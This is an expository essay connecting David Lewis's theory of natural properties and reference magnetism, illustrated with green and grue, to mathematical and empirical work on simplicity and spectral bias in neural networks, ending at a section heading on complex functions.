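# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the eligibility of learned features as referents of value terms

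## Eligible properties and learned features

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many functions (rules that assign an output to each possible input), and training settles the network on one of them. That function is often simple by some stated measure, a tendency machine-learning researchers call simplicity bias.

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of language. Speakers have applied a word to a finite number of things, and many properties fit all of those uses. Yet the word refers to one of those properties, or near enough. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that the properties themselves help to settle which one. Some properties, which he called natural, mark objective divisions in the world. He held that a property's eligibility, meaning its fitness to be what a word refers to, comes from its naturalness.

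Simplicity bias and eligibility are both relevant to value terms, which are words that evaluate, such as "good", "harmful" or "fair". People apply these words differently and argue about them, and developers now train AI systems to avoid "harmful" outputs without an agreed definition of harm. If networks tend to learn certain properties, and those properties are the eligible ones, then what a network learns might be evidence about what value terms refer to, or might even help determine it. Both conditions need examining, and the first step is to explain why philosophers wanted a notion of eligibility.

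### Why use leaves reference open

In two papers and a book published between 1977 and 1981, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the view that our best possible theory of the world might still be false. Van Fraassen observes in *Putnam's Paradox* that Putnam's text contains several arguments against several positions. Lewis (1984), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, isolates one of the arguments and sets it out as follows.

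A new word can get its reference from a description. If a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, "Jack the Ripper" thereby refers to whoever did them. This works because the other words in the detective's sentence already refer. Lewis's "global descriptivism" applies the same method to the whole vocabulary at once, so that the correct interpretation of a language is whichever one makes the speakers' total theory true. The problem is that far too many interpretations make the theory true.

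Reinterpreting the words of a language can leave the truth value of every sentence unchanged. Suppose a language has three names, "Lawn", "Sky" and "Coal", and one predicate, "green". On the ordinary interpretation, the names stand for the lawn, the sky and coal, and "green" stands for the class whose only member is the lawn. On a second interpretation, "Lawn" stands for the sky, "Sky" for coal, "Coal" for the lawn, and "green" for the class whose only member is the sky. "Lawn is green" is still true, because the sky belongs to that class, and "Sky is green" and "Coal is green" are still false. Nothing in the speakers' theory therefore favours one interpretation over the other. Three named things allow six such interpretations, including the ordinary one, and ten allow 3,628,800.

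Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, gives the general recipe. An interpreter picks any permutation of the things in the world, lets "est blanche" apply to a thing just when the permutation maps it to something white, and adjusts the other words to match. Requiring an interpretation to preserve the conditions under which each whole sentence would be true, as well as its actual truth value, does not obviously help, because the permuted scheme can preserve both, as Williams (2011) points out in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*. "That puffin" could then refer to a small furry creature in orbit around Alpha Centauri.

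Putnam concluded that a theory which passes every test cannot be false. He argued that if the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some interpretation makes it true, and nothing rules that interpretation out. Lewis found this conclusion incredible. He argued that since an ideal theory could be false, something besides the speakers' theory must constrain reference.

Putnam replied to any proposed account of what fixes reference that it was just more theory. Suppose someone proposes that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. This proposal consists of sentences with words like "causal" in them, and a deviant interpretation can make those sentences true as easily as any others. Lewis answered that this misreads the constraint, which requires the interpretation itself to link words to their causes, not to make our sentences about causation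 true. He granted that a sceptic who keeps asking how the words of each answer got their reference will never lose the debate, but thought this didn't make the sceptic right.

### Natural properties

Lewis looked for a constraint on reference in the things referred to. He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist but had suggested it as the reply realists ought to make. Lewis did not favour a causal constraint, because he thought that when causes matter to reference, it is mostly because speakers have them in mind, which makes them part of the theory again.

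In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts every class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike. A small minority of properties make the things that share them resemble each other, and the causal powers of things depend on these properties. The perfectly natural properties rank highest among them. Lewis expected physics to discover these, and gave mass, charge and the colour and flavour of quarks as likely examples.

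Properties that are not perfectly natural can still be more or less natural. Lewis ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, and placed all four far above the countless arbitrary classes. The ranking is meant to be independent of anyone's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, a more natural property would still have been more natural if intelligent life had never existed. Many philosophers reject the idea of naturalness as a projection of human concerns onto the world. Those who accept it can disagree about which properties are perfectly natural, and someone who believes in irreducible moral facts may well include goodness.

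Lewis also had a measure for lower degrees of naturalness. One property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is shorter and less complex. Long chains of definition connect physics to cats and pencils, and far longer ones connect it to utterly miscellaneous classes.

Lewis responded to Putnam's argument with the theory that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances eligibility and use, where use is how speakers are disposed to apply their words. An interpretation does well on use if the sentences that speakers are firmly disposed to assert come out true on it, and well on eligibility if it assigns natural properties to the predicates. The view that words refer, other things equal, to the more natural of the candidate properties is called reference magnetism.

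### Green against grue

The standard test case comes from Nelson Goodman, who introduced the word "grue" in 1954. Given some time *t*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observed it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observed it before *t*. Every green thing observed before *t* is therefore also grue.

Suppose a small community has the word "verd". Before *t*, its members look at 100 things and say whether each is verd. They call the green things verd and the blue things not verd, except for three times in bad light when they call a blue thing verd. They have no settled dispositions about anything first observed later. Does "verd" mean green or grue?

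We can score use by counting the verdicts that come out true. The same 97 of the 100 verdicts are true whether "verd" means green or grue, because everything green in the sample is also grue, and vice versa. For eligibility, we can use a toy measure that Williams draws from Lewis's writings, which counts the logical connectives in a property's shortest definition. If we assume for now that "green", "blue" and "observed before *t*" need no definition, green takes no connectives. Grue is "(green and observed) or (blue and not observed)", which takes four. We subtract a point for each connective.

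| Candidate meaning of "verd" | Verdicts made true, of 100 | Connectives | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Grue | 97 | 4 | 93 |

The candidates fit usage equally well, so the more eligible one, green, is the referent. One point per connective is an arbitrary rate for weighing eligibility against usage, but any rate above zero gives the same result in a tie.

The rate starts to matter when use favors grue. Suppose the community also has firm dispositions about 50 more things first observed after *t*, and its members would call the blue ones "verd" but not the green ones. Then 147 of the 150 verdicts are true if the word means grue, and still only 97 if it means green. Green wins only if the penalty for each connective is more than 12.5 points. At any lower rate, the word means grue. Lewis wanted use to be able to outweigh eligibility in this way, since the English word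 "grue" means grue because Goodman deliberately defined it so. Lewis also said that the terms of trade between use and eligibility are vague, so some words will have no single correct interpretation.

English speakers differ slightly from the first community, because they would go on calling new emeralds green after *t*. Putnam's argument restores the tie by also reinterpreting the rest of their vocabulary, so that some gerrymandered property other than grue fits their use of "green" as well as green does.

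### Trouble with counting

None of the three predicates in the example is perfectly natural. Suppose that defining green in the vocabulary of physics takes 1,000 connectives, defining blue takes another 1,000, and defining "observed before *t*" takes 200. Substituting these definitions into the definition of grue gives 1,000 + 1,000 + 200 + 200 + 4 = 2,404 connectives. Unless grue has an unnoticed shorter definition, green is still simpler to define.

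But green may have no finite definition. Sider (1995), in *Sparseness, Immanence, and Naturalness*, observes that many of the properties we want to rank can't be finitely defined in perfectly natural terms. The perfectly natural properties still determine which things have them, but only a language with infinitely long formulas could define them, and those formulas will presumably all have the same infinite length. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this worry to green and grue. If both definitions are infinite, their lengths are no longer 1,000 and 2,404, and the measure ranks the two properties equally, so eligibility can't break the tie between them, which is why Lewis introduced it.

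Sider had other objections to the measure. Length depends on which logical words are available. With a single connective meaning "if … then … otherwise", grue needs one connective where the table counted four. Perhaps "or" should count for more than "and", since disjunctive properties tend to group unlike things, but nothing determines how much more. And if every particle has smaller parts with properties of their own, without end, there may be no perfectly natural properties to start the definitions from, though some properties would surely still be more natural than others. Sider thought it simpler to treat "more natural than" as a basic, undefined notion.

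According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, Sider had become optimistic by 2011 that the properties of interest have finite definitions, though he allowed that factors other than length also matter. In 2022, Gómez Sánchez held that properties such as being in pain are more natural than some properties with strictly simpler definitions. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, advise against counting symbols too rigidly, and think that scoring a definition by the size of the smallest abstract computer that prints it out would fit the spirit of Lewis's idea.

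Most philosophers who accept naturalness are surer that green outranks grue than they are of any formula for the ranking, and they treat length of definition as a rough guide. This is reasonable, but it means there is no agreed procedure for measuring how natural a property is. Anyone comparing naturalness with another kind of simplicity therefore has to rely on cases where the ranking is clear without such a procedure.

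### A toy theory and the fuller account

Lewis offered the balance of use and eligibility as a toy theory, good enough to answer Putnam on Putnam's own terms. He said in the 1984 paper that it would be better to start with thought and then move on to language. Many readers have nonetheless taken the toy theory to be his actual view. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, calls this the "orthodox" interpretation, on which a predicate means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with its usage. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held this view, and that naturalness could be dropped from his actual theory without much damage.

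Lewis's actual theory has three stages. The first assigns beliefs and desires to a person. The assignment must fit the person's behaviour, so that they tend to do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true, and it must avoid contents that are too unnatural. The second stage uses conventions to assign truth conditions to whole sentences. In a community that speaks English, people try to say "it's raining" only when they believe that it is raining, and they expect the same of each other. The third stage assigns meanings to single words by finding the best systematic theory that yields those truth conditions. Naturalness matters most at the first stage. Lewis later used it at the second stage too, to extend the conventions to sentences too long for anyone to use. At the third stage it presumably helps determine which theory of word meanings is best, though he never spelled that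 out.

Behaviour alone does not determine what someone wants or believes. In Schwarz's example, a woman orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour fits a desire for mushroom soup, but it fits equally well a desire for mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, together with the belief that she has now been given such soup. Lewis would reject the second interpretation as too unnatural. Schwarz argues that facts about what people tend to want already rule it out, without an objective ranking of properties.

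Lewis's description of the first stage includes a term also used in machine learning. He wrote that interpreters work with presumptions about the "inductive biases and basic values" that a person can have, including a bias toward believing that things are green and not grue. On his view, a state cannot count as a belief unless it respects this presumption, so the presumption is not a discovery about human psychology. He also rejected the idea that properties are natural *because* minds like ours think in terms of them. His notion of eligibility differs from what Williams calls parochial eligibility, which is set by what is salient or simple for some kind of thinker.

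One can believe in reference magnetism without any of this machinery. Dorr and Hawthorne propose a minimal version, on which, other things equal, the more natural a property is, the wider the range of physically possible circumstances in which someone refers to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that if there are intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other.

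Ordinary judgments about old theories also lend some support. Newton's use of "mass" did not distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Many people would still say that Newton was talking about rest mass and had some false beliefs about it. Williams sees the same pattern when people find deep tensions in the everyday idea of justice and conclude that they had been mistaken about justice, rather than that the word was confused. The justice example is relevant here because it involves a value term. But the judgment is far from universal, and it is hardest to defend in the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, where two communities guide their actions by "good" but apply it to different things.

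### How a network comes to compute one function

A network's architecture fixes how many units it has, how they connect, and what each one does with the numbers it receives. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. The weights are adjustable, and the largest networks have many billions of them. The architecture and weights together determine the function the network computes, so the same architecture can compute different functions with different weights.

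Training chooses the weights. They start at small random values. The network receives an example, say a photograph with the label "cat", and produces an output. A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

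Repeating this over many examples is called gradient descent. In the process, the network learns to respond to particular properties of its inputs, such as fur, a curved edge or an angry tone. A feature is a property that a network represents internally or relies on for its output.

Training examples alone do not determine which function a network will learn. Suppose each input consists of five yes-or-no facts. There are then 32 possible inputs, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) functions that assign a yes or no to each. If the training data give the correct answers for 20 of the inputs, the other 12 remain free, so 4,096 functions fit the data perfectly but disagree about the rest. For photographs, the number of fitting functions is too large to write out. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these functions over the others. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions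 that are simple by some stated measure.

Green and grue show where such a bias can come from. A single unit can be given two inputs: *g*, which is +1 for a green thing and −1 for a blue one, and *d*, which is 0 for things observed before *t* and 1 for all others. The unit outputs "verd" when *ag* + *cd* + *b* is greater than zero, where *a* and *c* are its weights and *b* is a constant. It is trained on things observed before *t*, with the green ones labelled "verd". It classifies these correctly only if *a* + *b* is above zero and −*a* + *b* is below zero, so *a* must be positive. For "verd" to mean grue, the unit would also have to output "verd" for blue things and not for green ones when *d* is 1. That requires *a* + *c* + *b* to be below zero and −*a* + *c* + *b* to be above zero, so *a* must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the architecture rules out grue before training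 begins.

A network with a layer of units between input and output can compute grue as easily as green, in the sense that suitable weights exist for each, but gradient descent will not favour them equally. The gradient for every weight attached to *d* contains *d* as a factor, and *d* is 0 in every training example, so those weights stay at their small starting values. When the network later receives an example with *d* = 1, it will usually treat it much as it treated the others and call it verd if it is green, even though the training data fit grue equally well.

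In a way, the network learned the more natural property, though it was given no information about naturalness. But this result depended on how a person chose to encode the inputs. The first input encoded whether a thing was green or blue. If it had encoded whether the thing was grue, the same single unit could have learned grue but not green. Architecture-relative simplicity is how easily a given network design, with a given input encoding, expresses or learns a function. It therefore varies with the design and the encoding, whereas naturalness, as Lewis conceived it, does not depend on anything people design.

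The features a network learns most easily may also be natural in Lewis's sense. Engineers may choose encodings that already follow real divisions in the world, or those divisions may be of a kind that almost any workable design can learn easily. But a network's simplicity bias may instead reflect little more than its design.

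## Mathematical results on what networks learn first

For some simple network designs, mathematicians have worked out which functions the network favours. Their best-developed result concerns spectral bias, the tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones.

### Functions as sums of waves

Almost any function of one number is a sum of sine waves. Outdoor temperature over a year, for example, is roughly a slow wave with one cycle, for the seasons, plus a fast wave with 365 cycles, for day and night, plus many smaller waves for the weather. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes, and its amplitude is its height. The Fourier transform of a function gives the amplitude at each frequency. A network with spectral bias, trained on a year of hourly temperatures, would learn the seasonal cycle long before the daily one.

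Functions with many inputs have frequencies too. If the input is a picture with 784 pixels, the frequency measures how quickly the output changes as the pixel intensities change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call this the response frequency, and distinguish it from the frequencies within a picture, where sharp edges are high-frequency. Spectral bias is about response frequency. A network can rely on sharp edges and still have a low response frequency, as long as its output changes gradually as the pixel intensities change.

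The two kinds of frequency may still be correlated in practice. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the activation functions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Activation functions are the functions that units apply to their summed inputs. In one version of the model, smoothing reduced sensitivity to fine detail in images by about a third and sensitivity to coarse detail by only 2%.

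### Fitting waves and handwritten digits

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the waves in order from lowest frequency to highest, even when their amplitudes rose from 0.1 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest. In that setting, the highest-frequency wave accounted for 100 times as much of the initial squared error as the lowest-frequency wave, so fitting it first would have reduced the error far more.

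The researchers then nudged the weights of trained networks in random directions. The low frequencies survived much larger nudges than the high ones, which suggests that only a small share of possible weight settings produce high frequencies.

They also proved a theorem about ReLU networks, in which each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. With *d* inputs, the amplitude of the network's function at a high frequency *k* shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*^(*d*+1) in almost all directions, and as slowly as 1/*k*² in directions perpendicular to the creases. High frequencies can be strong only if the weights are large, and gradient descent enlarges the weights gradually. Rahaman and colleagues offer this as one reason why networks learn high frequencies late.

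To test this on real data, they added a wave as noise to the correct labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Slow waves did lasting damage because the network learned them along with the digits. Fast waves barely affected the best score the network reached on new digits, since it learned the digits before the noise.

A second group independently found the same pattern and called it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018). Xu and colleagues extended the tests to a larger image network, VGG16, and to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Computing every frequency of a function with thousands of inputs is impractical, so they averaged each label with those of similar images to get a low-frequency part and treated the rest as the high-frequency part. The error on the low-frequency part fell faster in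 every case.

Some step-by-step methods fit high frequencies before low ones. The Jacobi method, an old technique for solving systems of equations, removes high-frequency errors first. When Xu and colleagues used it and a neural network to solve the same equation, the network fitted the low frequencies first and the Jacobi method fitted the high ones first. They also proved that in a network with one layer of smooth units and small enough weights, the lower of two unlearned frequencies has the larger gradient for nearly all weight settings.

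Their tests included the parity function, on which networks do badly. It multiplies together inputs that are each +1 or −1, so changing any one input reverses the answer. After training on 200 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten inputs, a network made large errors on the rest. The parity function has almost no low-frequency content, but a small random sample of it appears to have some. A network that starts by fitting low frequencies learns this accidental pattern.

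### Why slow patterns come first

The mechanism is easiest to derive for very wide networks. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, set out the standard argument. Let *r*ᵢ be the network's error on training example *i*, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight *w* at the rate

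d*w*/d*t* = − Σⱼ (slope of output *j* with respect to *w*) × *r*ⱼ

The error on example *i* changes because the weights change. Multiplying each weight's rate of change by the slope of output *i*, and adding over all the weights, gives

d*r*ᵢ/d*t* = − Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ

where *K*ᵢⱼ is the slope of output *i* times the slope of output *j*, summed over all the weights. It measures how far a correction on example *j* also moves the output on example *i*. Normally *K* changes during training. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that it stays fixed as the width of the layers goes to infinity, and they named it the neural tangent kernel.

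With *K* fixed, the equations have a simple solution. *K* only rescales certain patterns of error, called eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, when the inputs form a continuum), each by a number λ called its eigenvalue. The error *r* along such a pattern obeys d*r*/d*t* = −λ*r*, so a fraction exp(−λ*t*) of the initial error remains after time *t*.

For example, two similar inputs might have *K* = 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between the two. One eigenvector is the error they share, with eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. The other is the difference between their errors, with eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. At time 5, about 0.7% of the shared error remains (exp(−5)), but 95% of the difference remains (exp(−0.05)). If the correct outputs are 3 and 1 and the network starts at 0 for both, its outputs are now about 2.04 and 1.94. It has learned the average but barely distinguishes the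 two inputs. The difference between their errors takes until time 500 to fall to 0.7% of its initial value.

The same thing happens with many inputs. When neighbouring inputs have similar slopes, the corrections for errors with the same sign across a wide region reinforce each other, while the corrections for errors that alternate in sign between neighbours nearly cancel. Error patterns that vary slowly across the inputs therefore have large eigenvalues.

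For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are exactly sine and cosine waves. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network and shows that the time to learn frequency *k* grows as *k*². Experiments on real networks, some with ten hidden layers, gave exponents between 1.94 and 2.15. Single runs can differ greatly from this rule. In one demonstration, a network fitted a wave of frequency 4 after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 passes, roughly 440 times as many, to fit a wave of frequency 14 as well. The rule gives a ratio of about 12.

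Small design changes alter these results. Basri and colleagues proved that a two-layer network on the circle cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or more if its units lack the constants they normally add to their totals, though it can still learn even frequencies. Such a network easily learns a wave with four cycles but cannot learn one with three, which is no evidence that four-cycle waves are more natural. The exponent relating frequency to training time also varies. In the model studied in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026), the highest frequency learned grows only as the fourth root of training time, so doubling the frequency takes 16 times as long rather than 4 times.

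Later proofs cover more cases. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes how the results were extended from evenly to unevenly spread inputs, and *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats deep networks with various activation functions. But the exact learning rates still come mostly from the fixed kernel. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) objects that a fixed kernel gives little guidance on how to redesign a network of finite width. A more basic limitation for the study of learned features is that the kernel stays fixed because the weights of a very wide network barely move, so its internal features barely change either. The derivation therefore gives the order in which the network's outputs come to fit the data, but not which internal features an ordinary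 network will form.

### Changing the order

The way data lies in the input space affects which frequencies are easy for a network to learn. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with up to 20 petals, and trained networks to produce waves along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the sooner the network learned the high frequencies. A path around the flower keeps moving in and out, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary rapidly along the path.

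Engineers use this deliberately. Suppose a network must learn a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Ordinary ReLU networks produce a blur. Tancik and colleagues replaced the position *v* with Fourier features, the values of cos(2π*bv*) and sin(2π*bv*) for many frequencies *b*. Neighbouring positions then give the network quite different inputs, so *K* between them falls. If it fell from 0.495 to 0.1 in the two-input example, the eigenvalues would be 0.605 and 0.405, and the network would learn the difference about two-thirds as fast as the average.

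"Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains" trained networks on a quarter of each picture's pixels and tested them on the rest, scoring accuracy in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenfold smaller squared error. Fourier features raised the score from 19.3 to 25.6 for natural images, and from 18.4 to 30.5 for images of text, which have more fine detail. In a test on one-dimensional signals, increasing the features' frequencies kept reducing the error on the training points, but at very high frequencies the error between those points began to rise.

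Changing the activation function also works. In *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020) built networks whose units apply a sine. They scaled the first layer by 30 so that its units go through several cycles over the input range. On a short video, their network beat a ReLU network by about 5 decibels, which means it had about a third of the squared error. The networks trained slowly and fitted badly unless the starting weights were chosen to suit the sine.

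Other designs weaken the bias without using sine functions. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn the shape of the functions they apply. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), their eigenvalues are closer to equal, though their training can be less stable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that learned activation functions can suit some tasks better than those with the usual bias.

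*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) treats the preference for low frequencies as a special case of a preference for the dataset's principal modes, the patterns along which the inputs vary together most strongly. In the very deep networks it analyses, training fits these modes first. They are slow waves for the usual inputs, but when the inputs are built from features that oscillate around some other frequency, the network learns waves near that frequency before the slow ones.

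### Sensitivity in transformers

Language models are transformers, a design that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). No token lies partway between two others, so "slowly varying" has no direct meaning here, and theorists use sensitivity instead. For a function that answers yes or no about a string of bits, the sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Three functions recur in this research, and they compare as follows on three-bit strings.

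| Function | Answers yes when | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 0 of 8 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | there are more 1s than 0s | 2 of 8 | 1.5 |
| PARITY | the number of 1s is even | 0 of 8 | 3 |

Sensitivity is closely related to frequency. If we write 1 and yes as +1, and 0 and no as −1, every such function is a weighted sum of products of bits. FIRST is *x*₁, PARITY is −*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, and MAJORITY is ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The number of bits in a product is its degree, which corresponds to frequency. Average sensitivity is the average degree of the products, each weighted by the square of its coefficient. For MAJORITY that is ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5, as in the table.

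Several groups have found that transformers favour functions with low sensitivity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews this work. The bias is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older design for reading sequences. Models resembling BERT, an early transformer for text, learn simple functions first. Sensitive functions also correspond to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the error.

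One hypothesis is that a transformer learns the lowest-degree function that fits its training data, and so learns the effects of single inputs before interactions among many. For green and grue, let *g* again be +1 for green things and −1 for blue ones, and let *s* be +1 for things observed before *t* and −1 for the rest. Green is then *g*, with degree 1, and grue is *gs*, with degree 2. Both fit the training data, where *s* is always +1, and the hypothesis predicts that the network will learn green. As with the single unit, the prediction would reverse if the input encoded grue instead of green.

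Evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from experiments and from designs much simpler than transformers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) proved that transformers can generalise well on functions made of a few low-degree products. The proof assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions with low sharpness, which ordinary training may not find.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has at least *N*^((*D*−1)/(2*L*) − 5) strings of length *N* with sensitivity 0 once *N* is large enough. Here *D* is the network's width and *L* is its number of layers. By comparison, a yes-or-no function chosen at random has at least one such string only about 63% of the time.

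PARITY and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity 0, so for long enough strings a random transformer almost never computes either. MAJORITY has very many such strings, and the theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a sizeable region of weight settings computes MAJORITY. In their experiments, the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training. Transformers learned MAJORITY reliably but failed on PARITY.

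They also learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths, where the theorem does not apply. Strings may have to be very long before it does. For a network of width 768 with 12 layers, the exponent is about 27, and for strings of 100 bits the formula gives more strings than exist. Engineers add a small constant in one step of the calculation to avoid dividing by zero, and the theorem also assumes that this constant is zero. The researchers showed that when the constant is positive, no transformer can compute a function whose answer changes and keep a fixed margin of confidence as strings get longer. In that case, the limit of infinite length no longer separates MAJORITY from PARITY.

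If the bits are the basic vocabulary, FIRST has the shortest definition of the three functions, so it would count as the most natural under Lewis's idea that more natural properties have shorter definitions. It also has the lowest average sensitivity. Yet the theorem groups it with PARITY, because the theorem depends on how many strings have sensitivity 0. Measures of simplicity can therefore disagree even within this small family. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several measures that are not equivalent, and *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes another, which disturbs all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

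A preference for low sensitivity can also make a network learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) considers training data in which random errors corrupt some input bits, but the labels still follow the original bits. The function that best predicts the labels from the corrupted bits is often less sensitive than the true function. Transformers tend to learn this simpler function and then make errors on clean inputs.

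### Smooth functions and natural properties

A theorem of this kind can establish the order in which a network learns, given a stated architecture, input space and data distribution. Within those conditions it is better evidence than any number of training runs, because it covers every target function. Concluding that networks learn natural properties first requires another premise, that natural properties vary slowly over the network's inputs. The theorems can't establish this premise, because they apply regardless of what the numbers in the input represent.

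Some evidence from images supports the premise. Xu and colleagues found that the labels in MNIST and CIFAR10 have most of their amplitude at low frequencies, along the directions they examined. Whether an image shows a particular digit, a cat or a truck apparently varies slowly with its pixel values, which helps explain why networks generalise well on such images.

But many properties that vary slowly with pixel values are not natural. The average brightness of the upper left quarter of a picture is a weighted sum of pixel intensities, so a single unit can learn it, and it is as smooth as any function that depends on the pixels can be. Yet it does not correspond to any division among the things in the picture, and its value for the same cat changes with the position of the camera.

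With text, the premise is doubtful even for familiar properties. Adding "not" to "I will hurt you" turns a threat into a reassurance, though most other one-word changes would leave it a threat. The property of being a threat is therefore sensitive to small changes at some inputs and not at others, and the theorems do not connect its average sensitivity to how natural it is.

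## Sampling the functions that untrained networks compute

The theorems cover only certain designs. For others, researchers can sample untrained networks to find out which functions an architecture tends to compute. They give a network random weights, record the function it computes, and repeat this millions of times. If some functions turn up far more often than others, the bias must come from the architecture, the input encoding and the way the researchers draw the weights, since no gradient descent was involved.

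### The parameter-function map

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes such experiments using a map from each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings produce the same function. The probability P(*f*) of a function *f* is the share of random settings that produce it.

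A single unit is small enough to work out by hand. Take the earlier inputs *g* (+1 for green, −1 for blue) and *s* (+1 if observed before *t*, otherwise −1). The unit outputs "verd" when *ag* + *cs* + *b* is above zero. Suppose we draw *a*, *c* and *b* independently and evenly from the range −1 to 1. In half of all draws, one of the three numbers is larger in size than the other two combined, so its term settles every answer. In the other half, the answer follows whichever sign at least two of the three terms share. The sixteen possible functions then have these probabilities:

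| What the unit computes | Functions of this kind | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer for everything | 2 | 1/12 |
| One input, or its opposite | 4 | 1/12 |
| One answer for three of the four combinations, the other answer for the fourth | 8 | 1/16 |
| Whether the two inputs match, or whether they differ | 2 | 0 |

Here green, which copies *g*, has a probability of 1/12, and grue, which depends on whether *g* and *s* match, has a probability of 0. A uniform draw would give every function a probability of 1/16.

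We can also discard every draw that misclassifies something observed before *t*. Of the draws that remain, 40% compute green, 30% label everything observed later "verd", 30% label nothing observed later "verd", and none compute grue. This is a small example of the Bayesian picture of learning, in which P(*f*) is a prior (the probability of each function before any data arrive) and the training data only rule some functions out.

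### Seven inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. They checked that the network can express almost all of these functions, then sampled as many as ten billion sets of weights.

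If functions were drawn uniformly, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be roughly 10⁻¹⁹, but the network produced the same functions repeatedly. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank *r* had a probability close to 1/(88.7*r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, called Zipf's law. The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, which is 4 × 10³⁶ times its probability in a uniform draw. If the law holds at every rank, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion covers only the top ten or so of those orders. Drawing the weights from different distributions made very little difference.

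The researchers measured each function's complexity by writing it as a 128-bit string and applying Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm scans the string and adds each new stretch of bits to a dictionary, so repetitive strings need few entries. The complexity is the number of entries, averaged over a forward and a backward scan, times 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128). A string of identical bits is defined to have a complexity of 7.

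Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. High-probability functions also had short Boolean expressions and low scores on two measures related to sensitivity. When the researchers trained the network on functions of different complexity, it made more errors on new inputs for the more complex functions and did no better than guessing for random ones.

### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

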